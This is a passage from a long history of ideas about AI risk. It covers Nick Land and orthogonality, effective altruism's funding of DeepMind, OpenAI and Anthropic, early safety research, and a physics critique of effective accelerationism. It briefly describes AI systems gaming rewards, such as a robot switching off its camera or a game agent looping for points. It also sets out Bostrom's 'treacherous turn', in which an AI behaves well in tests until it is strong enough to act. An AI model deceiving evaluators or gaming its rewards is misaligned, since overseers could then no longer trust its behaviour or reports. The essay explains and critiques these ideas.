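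The community's best-known writers rejected the movement. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had written for LessWrong, explained neoreactionary ideas at length in 2013, then in October of that year published a long *Anti-Reactionary FAQ* disputing the movement's claims about history and government. The following month Yudkowsky responded to press coverage by denying that More Right was an acknowledged offshoot of LessWrong and saying that the rationalists were explicitly in favour of the Enlightenment.

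Claims about money and political influence are harder to check. Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* says only that Yarvin "is reported to be funded" by Peter Thiel and "is also said" to have had the ear of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. It adds that Land had no such access. The New Yorker's reporter saw Thiel slip into an event for Yarvin in Los Angeles in 2020. The reporter also repeats a rumour that Thiel paid for a futurist magazine whose founder organised a party for Land in San Francisco in 2026, but the founder would not confirm it. Land and Yarvin first met at that party, so for more than a decade Land had taken his neoreaction from reading.

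Land's connection with the rationalists also came through reading. On his blog, Xenosystems, he was clearly reacting to them when he argued against Bostrom and the idea of Friendly AI.

### Land against orthogonality

Land rejected the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. Safety researchers, following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, regard drives towards survival, resources and greater ability as means to whatever final goal a machine has. Land thought these drives were the only goals that mattered in the long run, because every final goal in nature had started as a means to something else. People enjoy food for its own sake, for example, but their ancestors came to enjoy it because eating kept them alive. He expected a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence to beat any mind that served some other purpose.

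Land also had an argument for welcoming this. In a thought experiment popular with rationalists, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he opposes killing now. Rationalists expected an AI to protect its goals in the same way. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might alter his values in ways he can't foresee. A reader quotes the passage beneath *Book review: Xenosystems* (Taylor, 2024), by Jessica Taylor, who once worked at MIRI. Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks any answer except no contradicts itself, presumably because a person who argues for another answer is already relying on thought.

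The same reader objects that Gandhi has more than two choices. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what preserving his values would mean. Land's claim of contradiction is also weak, because people rely on thinking to get what they want without valuing thought above everything else.

The argument from competition is better, but it runs into a difficulty. An AI that wants only paperclips has the same reasons to improve itself as Land's ideal mind, and can put off making any paperclips until it has beaten its rivals. A mind with a fixed goal loses only if protecting the goal slows it down. It might, because such a mind would have to check that each improvement left the goal alone. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a careless mind becomes 10% more capable with every round of improvement and a careful one 9%. After a hundred rounds the careless mind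 is ahead by a factor of

(1.10 ÷ 1.09)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5.

That could decide a long race between equals, but it would matter much less if the careful mind had started ten times as capable. So Land may be right that competition favors some goals over others, but a thesis about which minds are possible can be true even if some of those minds tend to lose.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Taylor looks for a position in between, calling orthogonality a bad metaphor and crediting Land with inspiring many of the thoughts behind that view, without adopting his conclusion. Alexander had already accepted much of Land's picture of competition eroding everything people value in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), but he drew the opposite conclusion, that humanity needed a superintelligence that shared its values to stop this erosion.

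Land and the safety camp therefore both think that a superintelligence would be very hard to control and that an uncontrolled one would probably not keep humans around, but Land doesn't regard that as a reason to prevent superintelligence.

### Land and the Extropians

Evans calls accelerationism "the British cousin" of Extropianism. The two movements were contemporaries, and both admired markets and expected technology to carry intelligence beyond human limits. But Evans points only to similarities and doesn't name anyone who took ideas from one group to the other, and contact between them remains undocumented. Land spoke of a "singularity" fourteen months after Vinge's talk to NASA, and he may have got the word there. He could also have found it in Deleuze, who had used it for years in a sense taken from mathematics.

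The movements differed over who should benefit. A 1995 Ottawa Citizen report described the Extropians as celebrating "possibility, freedom and boundless growth", and they wanted these things for themselves. According to The Observer, Max More was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics company Alcor, which implies that he cared whether particular people survived. He would have considered a future full of brilliant machines a failure if every human had died. Land expected roughly that future, and said "I have no interest in human liberation".

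Moravec and the Yudkowsky of 1998 come closer to Land. Yudkowsky's trust that greater intelligence would correct its own aims closely resembles what Land later asked of Gandhi, but Yudkowsky lost that trust once he stopped expecting machines to find the right answer by themselves, which Land had never expected. At the party in San Francisco in 2026, the musician Grimes asked Land whether machines could be made to serve human ends or would eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that eating the universe was more beautiful.

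## Effective altruism, the AI laboratories and safety research, 2011–2022

While Land was writing about machines beyond human control, few people were trying to find ways to control them, and they had little money. In August 2011 Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, told a physics conference in Copenhagen that people would soon create an AI superior to themselves and that he feared it would wipe them out. The physicist who described the talk in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) wanted to give an intelligent reply but knew little about the subject. By 2022 wealthy donors were funding work on the risk, and universities had centres for studying it. Several of the people who shared this fear, including Tallinn, had also funded the laboratories building the technology.

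### From poverty to existential risk

Effective altruism started with global poverty. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that could show they saved lives cheaply, and philosophers at Oxford soon began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to such causes. They thought a stranger's life mattered as much as a neighbour's, however far away, and many came to think the same of people not yet born. That leads to longtermism, the view that influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. Bostrom had already argued that the best way to do so was to prevent extinction. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein says that nobody represents the movement's "dual and sometimes warring impulses" better than Karnofsky.

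Karnofsky resisted the second impulse for years. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and advised against giving it money. One of his objections was that an AI could be a tool instead of an agent. A map program plans a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky saw no reason why a much more powerful program couldn't work the same way.

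Bostrom considered this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and replied that a program searching hard enough for a plan might find one with harmful steps that its user would not recognise, and that the search itself might start to behave like an agent. Most of the book's argument was already familiar to readers of the rationalist blogs. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* points out that a machine can threaten humanity without consciousness or ill will. Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn". A weak AI with bad goals has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to act on them, so good behaviour in tests may reveal little about what it will do later.

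The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded in 2014, took these arguments to people who built AI. In January 2015 it brought leading researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico, and soon afterwards Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Karnofsky had assumed that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about AI risk. He concluded that they did not as he got to know them and saw how they responded to the conference and to Bostrom's book. In 2016 he wrote for Open Philanthropy that he had once seen AI risk as a "strange preoccupation" of effective altruists and now thought they had been early to notice an important problem.

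The lack of a good rebuttal is some evidence for an argument, but most of those experts had spent little time looking for one. Karnofsky had also changed his mind about the people making the argument. In the same essay, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he recalls thinking that effective altruists were too quick to accept extraordinary claims. By 2016 he considered them his organisation's closest thing to a natural "peer group". It is hard to tell how much his growing respect for them made their argument about AI more convincing to him.

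His organisation had begun as GiveWell Labs in 2011. According to Open Philanthropy's *Press Kit*, it became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became independent in 2017. Now called Coefficient Giving, it got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It chose causes that were important, neglected by others and tractable. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky announced that it would make a larger "bet" on AI that year than on its other areas. By October 2016 it had given the field about $7.5 million, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, including $5.5 million to start a centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, an eighth of what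 it had already promised OpenAI.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg was worried about AI before he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch had already given him a $10,000 prize for his academic work on superintelligent machines. In 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction soon after reaching human level might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

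Legg thought researchers could settle a few theoretical questions about safety in advance, but could hardly make a machine safe before they understood how it would work. He also thought too few people were aware of the danger, but feared that companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race if they noticed it late.

DeepMind's founders reached Thiel through people who shared this worry. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to get Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that they discussed bishops and knights at the Singularity Summit, and that Hassabis described his company the next day at Thiel's house. Thiel and his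 firm invested about $2.25 million. Mallaby believes no one else was "crazy enough" to invest in an AI startup whose first product was more than a decade away. Tallinn's fund joined later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Hassabis then met Musk, who planned to settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis pointed out that a superintelligent machine could follow people there. Musk had not thought of this, and he invested. When Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for about $650 million, the founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Musk, who according to Mallaby had tried to buy the company himself, lost his stake in it.

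### OpenAI and the quarrel with Page

Metz and colleagues describe an argument between Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page expected that people would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Page was defending a form of succession similar to what Moravec had written about in 1988, but the similarity doesn't show that he got the idea from Moravec.

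As Roytburg reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026), Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because of this insult. That is doubtful, because Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, suggested the project to Musk on 25 May 2015, and Musk agreed to a detailed plan on 24 June, before the party. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, which would fit Musk's testimony, and Musk and Larry Page may have argued about it more than once.

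*OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces the messages, using material from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and from the company's website. Altman began by writing that he had wondered whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", the same comparison Yudkowsky had used in 1998. Five people would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Moskovitz, Bill Gates and eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

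OpenAI's founders hoped to make AI safer by spreading it widely. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, thought that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check, much as Hanson had argued. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that openness might increase the danger, and pointed him to an essay in which Scott Alexander argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps the least careful builder. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

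Musk remained preoccupied with DeepMind, which he said was causing him "extreme mental stress". When he later sought control of OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to give Musk the chance to create one himself. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after donating about $38 million. He sued OpenAI in 2024, and Altman testified at the trial that the founders had not wanted any single person to control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

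Between these events, OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI* (2017) explains that it mainly expected to gain influence. Karnofsky would join the board, help oversee safety and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if somebody developed transformative AI within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. The record also discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

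### Anthropic

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on large language models. He thought Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 pushed OpenAI in too commercial a direction. Five people told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and others asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed, they left, and in 2021 a group of about 15 started Anthropic.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then effective altruism's most famous donor, led the $580 million second round in April 2022. FTX collapsed that November. Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. He has defended it by arguing that well-known founders have no trouble raising money elsewhere. This may be true of Anthropic, which later raised billions from Amazon and Google, but it was probably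 less true of DeepMind in 2010.

Metz and colleagues write that Anthropic planned to build AI the way effective altruists thought it should be built, under very tight controls. Its founders are more reserved about the connection. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. People can share a movement's donors without accepting its name or all its beliefs, but the money and the personal ties are on record, so Anthropic descends from effective altruism in the sense used here.

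### Safety research in machine learning

Some safety research grew out of ordinary engineering and had nothing to do with transhumanism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might overcome some of their designers' limitations and come to dominate people. Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, often quotes Wiener on the need to be sure that a machine's purpose is the one people really want. In 2013 researchers at Google and elsewhere found that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a program mistake a school bus for an ostrich, a flaw worth fixing regardless of any theory of superintelligence.

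*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) presented safety as a set of practical research questions. Amodei, Christiano, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, John Schulman and Dan Mané defined an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They described five problems, using a cleaning robot as their example:

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room |
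| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess, or switch off its camera, because it earns rewards for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask its owner about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try out new ways of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory with habits it learned in an office, where they were safe |

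A programmer could try to solve the first problem by subtracting points for every change the robot makes to the room, but cleaning is a change too. If the programmer subtracts points for any change, whoever makes it, the robot has a reason to stop other people from moving things. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but then someone has to decide what counts as doing nothing.

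Researchers could test such ideas on existing systems. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

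A year later Christiano, Legg, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to get around such failures by learning the goal from people. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

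eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ).

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, described a way to train a program using human judgments. A person watches pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and chooses the better clip in each pair. A second program learns to score the clips so that the scores predict the person's choices. If it gives two clips scores of 2 and 1, for example, it predicts about a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. The first program then practises to earn high scores. About 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be very hard to specify in code.

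This work brought the two groups together. *Concrete Problems* cites Bostrom but says that researchers can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, so an engineer could work on the subject without believing in an intelligence explosion. Two of its six authors also lived with Karnofsky.

### How the field spread its ideas

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group that shares ideas about what is worth knowing and how to find it out. They trace three ideas that brought several communities together: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself. They find that members developed and spread these ideas through online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

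A student could therefore meet the argument on a forum, get career advice from people who accepted it and find work funded by a donor who also accepted it. Agreement among people recruited this way is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that Bostrom's expert surveys were. But donors sometimes paid for disagreement. In September 2022, FTX's charitable fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI.

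Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual community, AI safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. They also defined the field oddly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition: safety research is any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They think this is the best definition to have, but that it conflicts with the field's habit of focusing on catastrophes from future systems. It would make work on biased algorithms or privacy safety research too, and critics of present harms would be colleagues rather than rivals.

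### Did the safety movement start the race?

Mallaby says that every early AI laboratory began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find funding, fear of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI's direction led to the founding of Anthropic. OpenAI also used learning from human choices, a method safety researchers had worked on, to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success made its rivals hurry.

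Other companies wanted the technology for commercial reasons. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, could recognise objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. They then auctioned their new company, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, beating Baidu and Microsoft. Fear of extinction played no part in the bidding. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Large companies would very likely have competed to build powerful AI even without Yudkowsky's writing. The movement probably made the race start sooner and added competitors, but nobody can say how much sooner.

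The founders reply that if somebody is going to build AI anyway, careful people should do it. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the aim was to "mitigate the downsides" and that he saw no contradiction in building a technology whose risks he understood. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that a careful company at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators might later require and learn what advanced AI can do. He also denies that the race is a coordination problem in which everyone would slow down if they trusted the others to do the same.

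Whether this justifies another laboratory depends on how much its arrival hurries the rest. Suppose, as an illustration, that a careless winner would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careful one 10%, and that a new careful laboratory has a one-in-three chance of winning. Its arrival lowers the overall risk to

⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 20% ≈ 16.7%.

But if the extra competition makes everyone cut corners and raises every risk by a quarter, the total becomes about 20.8%, which is higher than before. In this example, the newcomer lowers the total risk only if it raises the others' risks by less than a fifth, unless they copy its safety measures.

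The founders were also judging their own carefulness. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more careful than DeepMind's, who had made Google promise oversight, and Anthropic's founders thought the same of themselves relative to OpenAI's. Amodei said early on that Anthropic should stay close to the best existing models, which it needed for its research, but not race ahead of them. By 2026 Anthropic was itself at the frontier, and some effective altruists had begun to call its founders moderate accelerationists. One reader of the OpenAI emails preferred a simpler rule, that people should accept that AI will come but not hasten it themselves. Altman and Musk had considered that AI would come, but not that they should avoid hastening it.

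## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics, 2022–2023

In May 2022 a few anonymous Twitter users made speeding up AI a moral cause. Four of them, BasedBeffJezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle, published a newsletter about what they named effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the tweet in which Beff Jezos introduced e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several people replied asking what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was now just a buzzword.

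Beff and bayeslord were still anonymous in March 2023, when they debated AI safety in *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), an episode of the podcast Moment of Zen. That December, Forbes identified Beff as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, and a university laboratory's comparison of voice recordings supported the identification. Verdon had worked at Google on machine learning for quantum computers. In 2022 he co-founded Extropic, a startup that designs AI chips whose basic units work with probabilities instead of fixed ones and zeros. Extropic announced $14.1 million in funding the same month Forbes named him. He therefore had a financial interest in faster AI development, though his argument has to be judged separately from that interest.

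Verdon's training matters because he presents e/acc as a consequence of physics. Writing as Beff, he published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022, which contains an argument. It is hard to know how seriously to take some of his other writing, such as the post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024): "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." A puzzled LessWrong reader observed in *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism* that most e/acc discussion consisted of Twitter memes, and doubted that there was much rigour underneath.

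### The argument in the *Notes*

The argument depends on two ideas from thermodynamics. Free energy is energy that can still do work, like sunlight falling on a solar panel. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out and become useless, like the faint warmth of a pavement after sunset. To dissipate energy is to turn the first kind into the second. Beff's reasoning then runs as follows:

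1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and dissipates it. Beff takes this from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it dissipative adaptation.
2. Life is a case of this, because things that copy themselves use up energy faster. Intelligence is another, because it helps living things find resources.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whichever of them are useful to civilisation.
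4. Competition among many varied participants adapts to new conditions better than central control does.
5. People should therefore help this process along and not try to slow it down.

Beff writes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing energy, and that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". Beff's own quotation marks around "will of the universe" suggest that he knows the universe has no will, but the word "exponentially" comes from a theorem.

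### Crooks's relation

Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, compared the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards. One of his examples is a gas in a cylinder. Somebody pushes in a piston and compresses the gas, which passes some heat to the cylinder's walls. In the reverse process the piston moves out at the same speed and every particle retraces its path. Crooks showed that

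chance of the forward path ÷ chance of the reverse path = e^(entropy produced),

where e is about 2.718 and the entropy is in natural units. If a process produces 1 unit of entropy, it is 2.7 times as likely as its reverse. If it produces 10 units, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

Ordinary objects produce far more than 10 units. A billiard ball rolling at two metres a second has about a third of a joule of energy, and by the time friction stops it, that energy has produced about 80 billion billion units of entropy in the cloth. In principle, the atoms of the cloth could return the energy and send the ball back to the cue, but the odds against this are a number with more than 30 billion billion digits.

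The relation has also passed experimental tests at a scale where reversals do happen. *Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem* describes an experiment that used laser beams to pull single RNA molecules open and let them refold, measuring the work each time. The results fitted the relation even when the lasers pulled hard.

Beff needs a comparison between two different futures, but Crooks compared a process with its own reverse. A forest growing and a forest burning down are both overwhelmingly more likely than the same events in reverse, but that doesn't determine which of them will happen.

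### England's four terms

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, tried to bridge that gap. They considered a collection of particles in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings at a steady temperature, while some outside force does work on it. From its starting state the collection might reach outcome A or outcome B. They applied Crooks's relation to each and divided one by the other. After some simplifying assumptions, this gives

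ln(chance of A ÷ chance of B) = difference in disorder + difference in ease of return + difference in average dissipation − difference in fluctuations.

If the total is positive, A is more likely than B.

| Term | The more likely outcome, if the other terms are equal |
|---|---|
| Disorder | The one that more arrangements of the particles would produce |
| Ease of return | The one from which the system could more easily get back to its starting state, because low barriers make travel easier in both directions |
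| Average dissipation | The one that releases more heat on the way there |
| Fluctuations | The one that releases its heat more reliably, with less variation from one attempt to the next |

In the version of the paper published in 2016, closeness to thermal equilibrium takes the place of disorder.

Perunov and colleagues use a simple model to show how dissipation can steer a system without natural selection, since nothing in the model reproduces. A particle can hop left or right over barriers of equal height. An outside force then makes the left-hand barrier and the hollow beyond it rise and fall together. The particle mostly hops left when the barrier is low. The hollow is low then too, so the particle drops into it and gives off heat. The climb back out is always the same height, because the two move together. If the barriers are ten times as high as the typical energy of thermal jostling,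 the particle is about 148 times as likely to hop left as right when the left-hand barrier is lowest, and about 27 times as likely averaged over the whole cycle.

This gives Beff's first step some support. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review of the physics of the tiny machines inside cells, accepts that a system can adapt to the energy available to it without natural selection. However, *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial".

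But England and his colleagues proved a narrower claim than Beff's. Dissipation decides the outcome only if the other terms are about equal for each possible outcome, and they may not be. A system can also release a great deal of heat by repeatedly cycling through the same states. Perunov and colleagues point out that this raises the fluctuations in dissipation along with the average, so the two effects cancel and the system does not reach a new state.

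The heat in the formula is also the heat released on the way to an outcome, but Beff writes as if it were the heat released afterward. The two can differ. For example, a loud enough note can make a wine glass vibrate until it shatters, and the shards then absorb much less of the sound than the glass did. England doesn't think that dissipation must always increase over time.

### The tree and the universe

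*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds no mistake in the published derivation but argues, with a tree as its best example, that the derivation can predict very little about life.

A tree and its patch of soil, enclosed by a barrier that lets light and heat through but no matter, would meet England's conditions, since the sun supplies energy and the surroundings absorb heat. The leaves store some of the sunlight's energy as sugar and release the rest as heat. When the tree later burns the sugar, that energy becomes heat too. Without the tree, the same sunlight would fall on the soil and become heat directly. (Leaves and soil reflect slightly different amounts of light, but either could reflect more.) So the tree has no advantage over bare ground in average dissipation.

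The other terms make the tree less likely. Rotting soil is closer to equilibrium than living wood. If the patch starts with a seed, a dead seed could return to that starting state more easily than a whole tree could shrink back into a seed, though both are extremely unlikely. By this reckoning the patch should end up without a tree, and eventually it does. Real forests persist because trees scatter seeds, and understanding that requires studying seeds.

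The critic then applies the same reasoning to planets. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but much nearer the sun, so the two receive and dissipate about the same total amount of solar energy, yet only the Earth has life. The explanation must lie in chemistry and temperature, which a physicist would have to investigate separately before putting numbers into England's formula.

A defender of e/acc has a good answer to the example of the tree. Less than one part in a billion of the sun's light hits the Earth, and most of the rest escapes into space with its free energy unused. A civilisation that built solar collectors in space would dissipate energy that nothing nearby would otherwise have dissipated. Beff's vision of intelligence spreading to the stars fits this case much better than it fits an ordinary forest. But the formula also includes the barriers along the way, and extra dissipation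 at the end doesn't mean those barriers are low. Nobody knows how high they are between a planet with bacteria on it and a civilisation that can collect a star's light.

Beff also cannot apply the theorem to the universe as a whole. Both Crooks and England assume a heat bath and an outside force that does work on the system. The Earth has the sun to drive it and cold space to absorb its heat, but as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it. The critic concludes that ordinary thermodynamics applies instead, and that the universe can only use up its free energy and get colder. A defender could still say that parts of the universe behave as England describes. The critic accepts this, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that the universe as a whole favours civilisation.

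Entropy would be a strange goal. Digesting a kilogram of sugar produces roughly 50,000 joules per kelvin of entropy, while dropping it into a black hole as heavy as the sun produces nearly thirty billion billion times as much. Maximising entropy would therefore mean dropping the biosphere into a black hole, which Beff obviously doesn't want. He sometimes writes of turning free energy into entropy and sometimes of turning it into "utility". Only utility is something a person might want more of, but England's theorem is about heat, not utility.

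### Does more dissipation make life work better?

Beff calls organisms that consume energy faster "more optimal, thermodynamically speaking". Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, tested this kind of claim on models of three biological processes. One was kinesin, a protein that uses ATP as fuel to carry cargo inside cells. In a model fitted to laboratory measurements, they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar. Kinesin was most efficient at about 3.5 millimolar. Above that, it dissipated more energy and became less efficient. In a simulated chemical clock, a version that dissipated less energy kept better time than one that dissipated more.

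Life stops without dissipation, but these examples show that physicists can't tell how well a living process works from how much energy it uses. The review of molecular machines also describes a formula in which higher dissipation permits a higher maximum rate of growth. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, higher dissipation doesn't guarantee faster growth.

The step from organisms to economies has even less support. In *Dissipate to replicate*, a column about England's ideas, Buchanan (2015) noted that human societies have something like a metabolism, and have always used more energy in total as they grew richer, even while becoming more efficient. He thought this fitted England's picture "at least crudely", but when he asked whether a general principle lay behind it, he answered "Who knows." Such a loose comparison is reasonable in a column, but Beff builds a political programme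 on it, and a likeness between two curves doesn't show that they have the same cause.

### Fisher's theorem and the case for markets

To show that variety beats control, Beff turns to biology, and to a theorem that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. It relates how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half the members of a population leave 1.2 offspring each and the other half leave 0.8, so that the average is 1. If offspring take after their parents, the better half's descendants make up 60% of the next generation, and the new average is

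0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04.

The gain is 0.04, which equals the variance (0.2²). It would have been four times as large if the two halves had differed twice as much, and zero if everyone had been identical.

Beff states the theorem more or less correctly but concludes more from it than it supports. Fisher counted only differences that offspring inherit, and only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes directly. A worse environment or tougher competitors can cancel the gain. "Fitness" here also means success in leaving descendants, not benefit to anyone. Bacteria that resist antibiotics are fit, and a company can grow quickly by lobbying or by getting its customers addicted.

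The strongest objection to Beff's case is Bostrom's point that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. When a restaurant goes bankrupt, other restaurant owners are still in business and can learn from its failure. With AI, more variety could mean more chances of a fatal mistake. If ten laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 10%. Beff has to show that no AI experiment could fail in this way, and he can't use Fisher's theorem to do so.

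His practical case against planners is much better. He argues that regulators can only predict what a new rule will do with models simple enough for people to understand. The information that reaches them has degraded on its way up the hierarchy, and one corrupt official near the top can do enormous damage. Even total surveillance wouldn't solve the problem, because a society is too chaotic for anyone to steer using a model a person could understand.

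Someone who rejects Beff's physics can still accept all of this, because none of it depends on thermodynamics. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case in 1945, arguing that the knowledge an economy uses is scattered among millions of people and that prices bring it together better than any planning office could.

The argument is stronger against running an economy than against banning something specific. A government that took lead out of petrol had to predict only what lead does to children, not the whole economy. Prices also poorly reflect harm to people outside the transaction, and a risk of extinction would fall almost entirely on such people. And if society is too chaotic for anyone to predict the effects of slowing AI down, Beff presumably can't predict the effects of speeding it up either.

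### From "is" to "ought"

Even if all of Beff's physics were right, it wouldn't follow that people should help. A reader commenting on the *Notes* illustrated this with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat somebody's mother for cancer, on the grounds that the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor then gives a long and accurate lecture on the nitrogen cycle. Similarly, for most of history a large share of children died of natural causes, and people were right to try to prevent those deaths.

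The critic of dissipative adaptation adds that a law of nature, such as gravity, operates whether or not people support it. If people have a choice about growth, then whatever pushes the universe towards it can't be very strong. Land ran into the same difficulty when he described a process that nobody could control.

Beff's best reply is to supply the missing value himself, which he does in places. He writes that life and intelligence are a "very special state of matter", and that people should seek new sources of energy beyond the solar system to maintain it. On this reading, the argument starts from something most people care about, the survival of intelligence, and claims that growth is the best way to secure it. He adds that trying to hold civilisation still would be a "recipe for catastrophic failure". Moravec had argued much the same, and Bostrom also counted permanent stagnation as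 an existential catastrophe. But the safety camp wants a delay rather than a standstill, and thermodynamics can't help determine whether a delay would make survival more likely.

Another reply, which Vinge gave in 1993, is that competition makes restraint pointless. This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would hold, but it doesn't show that we should welcome its failure. The argument is also weaker if the main competitors can agree on a pause and check on each other.

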